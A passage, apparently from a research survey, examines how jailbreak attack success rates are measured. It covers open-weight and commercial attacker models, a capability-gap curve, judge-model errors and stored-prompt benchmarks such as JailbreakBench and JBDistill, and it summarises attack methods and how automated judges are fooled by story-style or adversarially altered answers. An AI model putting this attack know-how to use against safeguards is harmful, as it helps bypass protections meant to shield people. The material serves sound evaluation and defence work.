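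Stored prompts can also stop working when the target model hasn't changed. If a target complies with any prompt 5% of the time by chance, a search with 90 independent tries would find a success for 99% of requests. If the team kept only the winning prompts and sent each one to the same target again, about 5% would work. A team can detect this effect by replaying the prompts on the old target while it is still available. The effect can't explain the fall in JailbreakBench, because GCG's prompts came from a search on Vicuna and nobody had selected them for success on GPT-3.5.

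Keeping the same judge for the old and new answers removes some of its errors from the comparison, as Kaplan points out. With α, TPR and FPR as in the earlier formula for expected ASR, the measured change in single-try success is

(TPR − FPR) · (α_new − α_old).

If the judge counts failed attacks as successes at a constant rate, this no longer inflates the result, but the judge's errors still make the change look smaller than it is. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a real fall of 17.5 percentage points would appear as 14. This calculation holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. If the judge misses some of the new target's compliant answers because of their style, the target will look safer than it is.

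Small effects such as the −6 and +5 could also be due to chance, so the team should report how many verdicts changed in each direction. If the new judge reverses six verdicts out of 100, all from success to failure, a sign test gives p = 0.03. If it reverses ten from success to failure and four from failure to success, the net change is still −6, but p is 0.18.

### What researchers need to archive

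To repeat this analysis later, a team has to store:

- the test requests and every prompt sent, including the failed ones, in order
- the target's full answers, with the in-loop scores and final verdicts
- the instructions given to the attacker and the judges, and any system prompt for the target
- the settings, including temperature, reasoning level, answer length and query budget
- the exact model names, the date of each call and the service that handled it.

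The failed prompts matter because replaying only one prompt per request does not give a result comparable with a figure from 90 tries. JailbreakBench's sample record of a 30-query search contains a single prompt and answer. Researchers can use it to check whether that prompt still works, but not whether one of the others would now succeed instead.

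## Experiments with open-weight attackers

Once a research team has downloaded an attacker model, no provider can update or retire it. But the downloaded model may produce weaker attacks, and weak attacks make every target look safer.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They used 22 open-weight attackers from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They first removed the models' refusals, so the results reflect how well each model attacks and are not distorted by prompts it refused to write.

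The 29 targets came from the same families and from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs, over 150 of which had a commercial target. Each attacker used up to four methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP (which rewords a request with persuasion techniques) and Crescendo (which spreads the attack over several turns of conversation). The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 25 tries for each.

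The attacker model also judged the answers during the search. Afterwards, HarmBench's judge, which had no part in the search, scored every answer. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues kept the highest of the methods' success rates. A rate near 50% on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the trends across many pairs are much better evidence than the result for any one pair.

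### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on the test. They report a strong rank correlation, above 0.88 in their introduction and above 0.84 in their results.

Scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, predicted attack success better than scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion. However, a more capable model tends to score higher in every subject, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasion directly.

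More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell gradually as the target's score rose toward about 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and fell quickly above that. A fitted curve explains 83% of the variation between targets, but only after Panfilov and colleagues left out four early Llama models that were much harder to break than expected from their scores.

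### The capability-gap curve

To predict the success rate for a given pair, Panfilov and colleagues use the difference in ability between the two models. They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score after the removal of its refusals, and t is the score of the target as its developer released it. The logit turns a proportion into a number with no upper or lower limit. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, they then fitted a straight line,

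logit(ASR) = k · gap + b,

which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The slope k shows how much a better attacker helps, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It leaves out the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, which the method fitted poorly.

The table shows what this median line predicts for some example scores.

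| Attacker's score | Target scores 0.50 | Target scores 0.75 | Target scores 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 51% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 43% | 20% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because no attacker in the study scored that high. When the attacker and target have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. On the median line, an attacker must score clearly higher than the target to succeed half the time, although Panfilov and colleagues call an attacker highly effective as long as it matches or exceeds the target.

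In a test of the approach, predictions from the curve for the Qwen2.5 family came close to the actual success rates against leading commercial models. This is useful support, but every target was more capable than every attacker, so the test covers only the part of the curve where success rates are low. It doesn't show how an equally capable attacker would do against a commercial model.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective. They assume a human attacker scores 0.898, for which the median line predicts an 11% success rate against a target that scores 0.95. This forecast is much less certain than the measured trends because it relies on a person's score on an academic test to measure jailbreaking skill, and small changes in score have large effects near the top of the scale. Raising a target's score from 0.90 to 0.95 widens its gap with the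 attacker as much as raising it from 0.62 to 0.775.

### When a low success rate reflects a weak attacker

The target is the same in every row of the table's middle column, but its predicted ASR ranges from 3% to 43%. A paper that reports only the 3% could make the target look safe even though a better attacker would often succeed.

Keeping the attacker fixed only partly solves this problem. Suppose a team uses the same downloaded attacker, which scores 0.62, against two versions of a commercial model, which score 0.75 and 0.85. The median line predicts that the attack success rate will fall from 14% to 5%. The team can rule out a change in the attacker as the cause of the fall, but the newer version may still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

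The fall could also be a real improvement in safety. More capable models may be better at recognising harmful intent, and newer models may have had more safety training. The study can't separate these causes, because developers rarely disclose how much safety training their models have had.

A low attack success rate can also reflect good safeguards. The four early Llama models (three from the Llama 2 family, plus Llama-3-8B) resisted even far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama-3-8B's training probably included attacks.

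Researchers can test whether a low success rate reflects a weak attacker or a strong target by running several attackers of different ability. If the success rate rises steeply with ability, the weakest attacker's low rate is weak evidence about the safeguards. If the rate stays low for every attacker, the safeguards are a more likely explanation. This test needs a reasonably large set of requests, because with 50, success rates of 3% and 14% differ by only five or six successes.

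A better in-loop judge may help less than a better attacker. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the in-loop judge. The success rate hardly changed when they counted a success on any of the 25 tries, but more capable judges gave higher rates when they counted only the prompt that the in-loop judge had ranked highest. A good judge was better at picking the best prompt, but its feedback did not seem to improve the prompts. A team that scores every answer afterwards can therefore probably use a cheaper in-loop judge. Both attackers were small, however, and a stronger one might make better use of the feedback.

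### No direct comparison with commercial attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used commercial models only as targets. Their curve implies that an open-weight attacker and a commercial one with the same benchmark score would do equally well, but they did not test this.

The paper comes closest to the question in its discussion of Crescendo, which did worse overall than PAIR and TAP with the same number of tries. It plausibly attributes Crescendo's original success to the use of GPT-4 as the attacker, but it doesn't test this by running Crescendo with GPT-4. The KDA results suggest that a commercial attacker isn't always necessary, since KDA's small open-weight attacker roughly matched GPTFuzzer, which uses GPT models.

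A direct test would run open-weight and commercial attackers of similar ability on the same targets, with the same budget and final judge, and would count refusals separately. Outside researchers would find this difficult because they can't retrain most commercial models to stop refusing. If a commercial attacker refuses 85% of requests, as GPT-4 did in Owiredu-Ashley's early experiments, its skill at writing attacks hardly matters. OpenAI's own researchers can avoid this problem, and for some experiments in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) they used an internal model trained only to be helpful.

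Even an open-weight attacker that never refuses may be less capable than its target. The leading commercial models that Panfilov and colleagues tested all scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the best of the 22 attackers. A team that tests today's best commercial models with an open-weight attacker will probably face the same disadvantage.

### An open-weight planner for rebuilding attacks

Fang and colleagues replaced the commercial models in Jailbreak Foundry's planner, coder and auditor roles in turn with the open-weight Kimi-K2.5, and measured the ASR of the finished attack. This tests how well a model understands and rebuilds a published method, rather than how well it writes jailbreak prompts.

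The experiments used three attacks: GTA, which is complex; ReNeLLM, which is of medium complexity; and PUZZLED, which is simple and was rebuilt from its paper alone.

| Version | GTA | ReNeLLM | PUZZLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three commercial models | 100.0% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as planner | 46.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as coder | 98.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 as auditor | 98.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% |
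| No planner | 94.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |

With Kimi-K2.5 as planner, the attack success rate fell by 54 points on GTA and 18.4 on ReNeLLM, and rose by 2.8 on PUZZLED. Replacing the coder changed the rates by −8.4 to +4.8 points, and replacing the auditor lowered them by 1.2 to 6.4. These ranges come from the paper's text and match the success rates. Some of the changes printed in its table do not match the rates, including a fall of 34 points beside GTA's rate of 98%.

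GTA did much better with no planner than with Kimi-K2.5's plan. Fang and colleagues suggest that a poor plan can be worse than no plan for a difficult attack, because the coder treats the plan as authoritative. They conclude that open-weight models could take over some of the work if the plan is good.

The experiment had only 15 runs, one for each combination of attack and change. Every new rate is an even whole-number percentage, which is consistent with samples of 50 requests. If the original versions were tested on samples of the same size, the 95% margin of error on ReNeLLM's drop would be about 19 points, so the drop might be due to chance. GTA's drop is far too large to be due to chance, but it came from one plan by one open-weight model, and a second plan from the same model might have worked better. The result is therefore weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

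### Attackers trained for the task

An attacker's strength depends on more than general ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve would fail if someone trained a weak model into a much stronger attacker, because its MMLU-Pro score might hardly change. Such training can also go wrong, as it did with ADVERSA's attacker.

Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker, a version of Llama-3.1-70B, on 10,724 examples for about ten hours on one graphics processor. In early tests with conversations of up to 30 turns, the attacker drifted away from its goal after about 15 turns and copied the target's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, its messages contained thanks for the target's thoughtful answers and no attack.

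He blames the training data, which consisted of single attacks without a long conversation. As a conversation grows, more of the attacker's input comes from a polite and helpful target, and the attacker begins to write in the same way. This explanation is reasonable, but he did not test it. In describing the data, he also mentions a program for generating multi-turn attacks, so it is unclear how far the training was limited to single turns.

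For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten turns and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker still refused three times. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three on the first turn and one on the second. In the others, the targets' compliance scores settled at a low level in the later turns, which he considers consistent with targets becoming more resistant under pressure. An attacker that drifted from its task would produce the same pattern, because a harmless reply to a harmless message also gets a low score. Readers would need the attack prompts to tell these explanations apart, but he withholds them from publication and offers them only to researchers on request.

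OpenAI has used far greater resources to train an attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a model of that name, which attacks the company's other models and supplies training data to make them more robust. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5 by self-play. They rewarded the attacker for each valid attack, and a varied group of defending models for resisting it and completing their tasks.

GPT-Red is mainly a tool for prompt injection. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI focused most of its efforts on those attacks, and Wallace and colleagues say the model has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. GPT-Red's results are therefore only indirect evidence about jailbreak testing.

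On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Access to the target explains part of this lead, since GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack and did significantly better when it could test attacks on the target before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

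A second comparison isolates the effect of the training better. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked the same coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, with the same tools and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, and its training included other tasks to preserve its general skills, so the two would probably score about the same on a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, and the capability-gap curve would not predict GPT-Red's advantage.

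This is encouraging for teams with open-weight attackers, since special training might make up for lower general ability. But few outside teams could afford training on OpenAI's scale, and Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained to break one target often do poorly against newer ones. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks an early version of GPT-Red had tailored to one of nine defending models did not always work on the other eight.

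Outside researchers cannot use GPT-Red. OpenAI calls its red-teaming models "internal-only" and says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that attackers can't exploit GPT-Red's skills. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model works too well to release.

No independent team can therefore repeat OpenAI's tests with the same attacker. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come in the user's own message. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate partly reflects training against this attacker. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% in tests of indirect injection that used attacks, datasets and a whole field of use that OpenAI had kept out of the training. An outside attacker with different training would be a useful check even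 if it were weaker. Outsiders can also find advanced attacks without GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research team independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective kinds of prompt injection.

### What a team gains and gives up

A downloaded attacker model is most useful in studies that compare targets or follow them over time, because its weights stay the same. Researchers can also set its temperature, inspect the probability of each token, correct faults in the message format, and retrain the model if it refuses. A commercial provider may not allow any of this.

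Running the attacker locally also keeps unpublished attacks more private. In ADVERSA, the commercial judges received the goal and the target's answer but not the attack prompt, so only the target's provider saw the attacks. If the attacker had been a commercial model from another company, that company would have seen them too, possibly before the target's developer could fix the weakness. A team that rents a hosted copy of an open-weight model loses some of this privacy.

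Hardware is the most obvious cost. Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations took 65 minutes on four large graphics processors. He had planned 6,000 conversations, which would have taken about 18 days at the same pace, but dropped the plan because of the cost. The attacker's lower ability is harder to deal with because it doesn't show up in a team's spending. A team can reduce the problem by using the strongest open-weight attacker it can run and publishing the attacker's benchmark scores and refusal rate with the attack success rate.

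An attacker model that doesn't refuse requests is also useful to criminals. A commercial provider can watch for misuse and block a customer, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Better open-weight models would help outside testers, but Panfilov and colleagues warn that these models also increase the risk to systems already in use.

This conflicts with reproducibility, because another team needs the attacker to repeat the study in full. Owiredu-Ashley lists his attacker model among the materials he releases, but withholds its successful prompts to prevent misuse. That precaution achieves little if anyone can run the model and generate similar prompts. Giving only vetted researchers access to the attacker would be safer, but fewer people could check the results.

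A fixed open-weight attacker is good enough to show that a target has a weakness, or to compare two defences under the same attack. It is much less suitable for showing that a leading commercial model is safe, because its success rate, apart from judging errors, is only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve. The bound becomes less informative as the target's lead in capability over the attacker grows.

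## Comparisons of commercial and open-weight judges

Judges are easier to compare than attackers because two judges can score the same stored answers, and people can then check which one was right. The published comparisons don't show that commercial models judge jailbreaks better than open-weight ones. In these comparisons, a judge can agree with people on one set of answers and do badly on another.

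### Agreement and the two kinds of error

Chao and colleagues tested six judges for JailbreakBench on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Of these, 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 from a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak pairs and agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority label counted as correct. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, give the split as 110 harmful and 190 safe answers, so the published error rates can be turned into counts. These are the counts for GPT-4:

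| | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| People: safe | 19 | 171 | 190 |

Agreement is the share of all answers that the judge and the human raters label the same way, here 271 of 300, or 90.3%. The false positive rate is the share of safe answers that the judge marks as harmful, 19 of 190, or 10.0%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that it marks as safe, 10 of 110, or 9.1%. False positives make an attack look stronger than it is, and false negatives make the target model look safer than it is.

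The next table gives the results for all six judges. The last column is calculated from the error rates, and the correct number in that column would be 110.

| Judge | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Answers marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 126 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 119 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 123 |
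| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 147 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 60 |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 222 |

In a 2024 comparison by Chao and colleagues, GPT-4, the only commercial judge, made 29 errors and the open-weight Llama-3-70B made 28, a difference too small to matter in practice. They chose Llama-3-70B because GPT-4 was expensive to query and subject to change. The older open-weight classifiers did worse, although Llama Guard 2 was only about three percentage points behind. Much newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B.

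The last column shows why totals are a poor test of a judge. Llama Guard 2 made nine more errors than Llama-3-70B, but its total was closer to 110 because more of its errors cancelled out. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes GPT-4o as closely consistent with human evaluation because GPT-4o marked 150 of 300 answers as unsafe and people marked 136. Those totals mean they disagreed on at least 14 answers, but they could have disagreed on many more.

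A judge's error rate also depends on the answers it is judging. If Llama-3-70B had wrongly marked 11.6% of Llama-2's answers as harmful, PAIR would have had about 12 apparent successes on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. It had none, probably because Llama-2 refused plainly and plain refusals are easy to judge.

### Newer comparisons

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five ran on the same open-weight Qwen model, and the sixth was the HarmBench classifier. On the first set, of 400 answers, the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels 88.3% of the time and did better than JailbreakBench's judging instructions, the reverse of the 2024 result.

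The two results are compatible. In 2024, many of the HarmBench classifier's false positives came from the 100 harmless questions, which Mu's first set doesn't include. Mu also ran JailbreakBench's instructions on a different model from the one Chao and colleagues wrote them for.

JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the best method on both sets. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The researchers who developed JADES also built the first set but not the second, so testing on their own data can't explain both results.

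When most answers are failures, a high agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. In Mu's second set, people counted 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always said "failed" would have agreed with them 78% of the time. Agreement was 85.5% with JailbreakBench's instructions, but the reported rates imply that people had counted 30 of the 85 answers judged successful as failures.

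Mu did not test a commercial judge. The studies that did compare the two kinds give no consistent advantage to either:

- *LatentBreak* (2025) found that GPT-4 as judge gave more variable success rates than the HarmBench classifier on one target, and was more prone to false positives.
- *Say It Differently* (2025) found the opposite weakness in GPT-4.1, which missed more subtly harmful answers than the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. This was a qualitative comparison, and the team still used GPT-4.1 as its main judge.
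- *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested current models on a related task, sorting 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-6 Astra caught 79% of the harmful requests and wrongly stopped 15% of the harmless ones. The open-weight GLM-5.3 caught 88% and stopped 12%. The confidence intervals overlap, and sorting requests is not the same as judging answers.

### A change of style

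Eiras and colleagues tested whether the style of an answer affects a judge's verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe answers from JailbreakBench and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news and stories without changing the content. People labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. Four open-weight judges then scored every version.

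The story style reduced the judges' accuracy the most. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers instead of 6, which raised its false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, missed 35 instead of 25. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed 6 instead of 1, which could be chance. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but wrongly marked three more safe answers as harmful. Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

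The HarmBench classifier marked 39 of 100 answers as harmful, down from 55. If a new version of a target model simply produced more stories, the attack success rate (ASR) measured with this classifier could drop by 16 points with no change in safety. Jailbreaks that use fiction could also look weaker than they are.

In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues altered the answers to mislead the judges. WildGuard, the best judge on ordinary answers, was among the easiest to fool and classified every harmful answer as safe. The study tested only open-weight judges, so its results don't show that commercial ones would do better.

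### Judging the output of real attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the answers that attacks actually produce. The team ran plain requests and four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, on four open-weight targets, using 100 requests from HarmBench. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, first picked out the answers it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of at least 3 counted as harmful. Only 1,437 answers, or 22%, reached that level. (The paper attaches this percentage to the harmless answers by mistake.)

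The team next tested four open-weight judges, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the answers. Half of these answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful did not solve the problem of low accuracy.

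These figures apply to hard cases, because the team labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already rated harmful. The sample leaves out most plain refusals, and StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every harmless answer in it. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

A judge can do badly on ambiguous answers and still have a high overall agreement rate. Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals and 100 ambiguous answers, of which 22 are harmful. A judge that is right on 99% of the refusals and 55% of the ambiguous answers agrees with people almost 95% of the time. But it reports about 56 successes when there were 22, and only about 12 of the 56 are real.

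Some of the errors may come from different definitions of "harmful". The human raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, while other judges may look for usable content or particular kinds of harm.

Judge errors could change which attack looks best. In one comparison, an attack that samples many answers per request had the highest ASR before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. This lowers the ASR too much when a request has several positive verdicts, since only one has to be right. The team therefore recommends collecting more than one positive verdict per request.

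The team excluded commercial models from this study because providers update or withdraw them without notice, and because sending them harmful material to judge often led to account suspensions. The risk of suspension is a practical reason to use open-weight judges even where a commercial one would be more accurate.

Four of these studies checked the HarmBench classifier, a downloadable model, against human labels. Although its weights are fixed, its agreement with those labels ranged from worse than guessing to nearly 90%.

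| Study | Answers judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 300, including 100 to harmless questions | 78% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 of the same answers, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Mu | 400 to harmful questions, including refusals | 88% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests | 45% |

### Disagreement between judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that averaging the scores of a panel of judges did not correct their errors, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

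*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) with three open-weight judges (Command A, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B). Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses to requests that were not jailbreaks, 56 about violence and other overt harms and 300 about matters such as financial advice and hiring decisions.

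The study uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because two judges that each label a random 95% of responses safe will agree about 90% of the time.

For the English responses about overt harms, the judges' alpha was 0.90 on refusal and 0.60 on safety. For responses about advice and decisions, they gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the responses, apparently labelled all of them safe. The clearest split was therefore between two commercial judges, not between commercial and open-weight ones.

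This study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Judges don't always disagree this much. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. They agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 answers for which both gave a usable verdict. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on answers to requests with a hidden purpose, and human annotators also agreed least on those answers.

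### The same label and the right label

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same answer the same label every time, and accurate if the label is right. A program that marks every answer as safe is perfectly repeatable but misses every harmful answer. *Same Attack, Different Judge* found that Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on repeated cases in one task, but the same model was one of the four judges that did little better than guessing in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

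Poor repeatability limits a judge's accuracy. If a judge reverses 8% of its verdicts on a second run, one verdict in each reversed pair is wrong, so its average error rate across the two runs is at least 4%. This is a disadvantage of commercial judges such as GPT-4, whose output can vary even with a fixed seed. Running a judge ten times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but not consistent ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly argues that repeated runs with one prompt measure only sampling noise, and that answering questions about the judge itself requires correct labels or varied wording.

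An open-weight judge can still be wrong, but another team can rerun it on the original answers to reproduce its verdicts and find its mistakes.

### One judge within a study and across years

Using one judge for every attack in a study, as Fang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, removes one reason for the results to differ. Kaplan argues that the judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it tests, because a constant judge's errors partly cancel in a comparison. The judge will still miss a change confined to the kinds of answers it can't assess correctly. The tests with rewritten answers suggest that its errors may also differ between attacks. A shared judge is good enough to separate success rates of 70% and 10%, but a gap of five percentage points may come from the judge's errors.

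A provider may change or retire a commercial judge over the years, and then nobody can score old and new answers with the same judge. A team that has downloaded a judge can use it to score both at any time.

Replacing a judge with its successor can also change more than its strictness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of test cases, but not clearly stricter on the wider pool. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments still differed between proposals.

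If a new judge differs from the old one only in strictness, the team can adjust the scores. If it ranks the answers differently, no adjustment will restore the old order, and the team has to score the old answers again with the new judge. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on examples of known quality before any switch. The check has to use the judge's actual task, because the new Mistral still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed code.

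For a judge that only labels answers as successes or failures, a team can use human labels to correct the measured rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected ASR on single tries gives

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is 1 minus the false negative rate. With GPT-4's error rates from JailbreakBench, a measured ASR of 40% becomes about 37%, but one of 12% becomes only 2.5%. The second estimate is very uncertain. The false positive rate comes from 190 safe answers and could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7%.

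The correction works only if the error rates hold for the new answers. A team therefore needs new human labels whenever it changes the judge, the judge's instructions, the target or the kind of attack. It needs them most when the measured ASR is close to the false positive rate, as it often is for well-defended models. The labeled sample should include answers that the judge marked as safe, because the team can't estimate the false negative rate without them.

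## Benchmarks that freeze prompts or use only open-weight models

Collecting new human labels for every judge and target is expensive, and a team needs fewer labels if less of its test changes from year to year. Benchmark designers can freeze the prompts by generating them once and sending the same ones to every later model. They can also use open-weight models for some or all of the roles.

JailbreakBench, built by Chao and colleagues, combines stored prompts with an open-weight judge. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes JBDistill, a method for turning existing attacks into a fixed prompt set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that targets only open-weight models. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that develops standard tests for computing systems. The table shows where each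 benchmark depends, or might depend, on commercial models.

| Benchmark | Models that wrote prompts | Targets | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Mixtral for PAIR, none for the other attacks | 2 open-weight, 2 commercial | Llama-3-70B |
| JBDistill | Mixtral, Gemma-7B, GPT-4, GPT-4o | open-weight and commercial | Llama-3.3-70B |
| MLCommons v1.0 | Qwen2.5-7B for one attack, others undisclosed | 8 open-weight | undisclosed |

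### JailbreakBench's stored prompts

For each attack, Chao and colleagues publish the prompts, the target's answers and the judge's verdicts, along with the attack's settings and the number of queries. The leaderboard adds the evaluation date and whether the model ran locally or on a hosting service. Readers can score an old answer again, or send an old prompt to a new model, without rerunning the attack. Publishing these records was unusual in 2024, when many attack papers had not released their prompts and websites where people collected jailbreaks had gone offline.

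The benchmark also has 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as one of the harmful ones, to detect models that refuse too much. Llama-2, which PAIR never jailbroke, refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna refused 9%. So some of Llama-2's apparent safety is unhelpfulness. Chao and colleagues flag any new model or defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

The judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with people about as often as GPT-4 did, so the benchmark lost little by using an open-weight judge. The target models are harder to replace. Half of the main results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI can withdraw either model.

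One result suggests that the stored prompts may have become less effective on a commercial target while it was still available. Chao and colleagues tested defences by resending each attack's prompts to the same target with the defence switched on. One defence rejects prompts with high perplexity. PAIR writes fluent prompts, and its success rate on Vicuna stayed at 69% with this filter, but on GPT-3.5 it fell from 71% to 17%. The filter examines only the prompt, and Mixtral wrote both sets, so the much larger drop on GPT-3.5 is odd. Many of the GPT-3.5 prompts may have stopped working by the time of the retest. Resending them without the filter would show whether they had, but only if the model had not changed again since then.

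### How JBDistill chooses its prompts

Zhang and colleagues wanted a prompt set as easy to reuse as JailbreakBench's and also easy to replace. To build a pool of candidate prompts, they applied four existing attack methods, including TAP and PAP, to 200 requests from HarmBench, targeting four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2).

Next they counted how many of the four models each prompt broke. The simplest selection rule keeps the 500 prompts with the highest counts and breaks ties at random. They reasoned that a prompt that works on several models probably exploits something they share, so it should work on others too.

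They then measured effectiveness, the share of the 500 prompts that succeeded on a model, averaged over ten models that had played no part in the selection. The selected prompts scored 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. HarmBench's plain requests, with no jailbreak added, scored 18.4%.

The 81.8% is a percentage of prompts, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) used so far is a percentage of requests. Zhang and colleagues also report the usual ASR, the share of the 200 requests that had at least one success. The table compares their selection rules on both measures. Its last column shows how many of the 45 model pairs the benchmark could distinguish, meaning that the 95% intervals of their success rates did not overlap.

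| Selection rule | Prompts that succeed | Requests included | Requests with a success | Model pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% | 39 |
| Highest counts | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 32 |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% | 38 |
| Mixture of the last two | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% | 34 |

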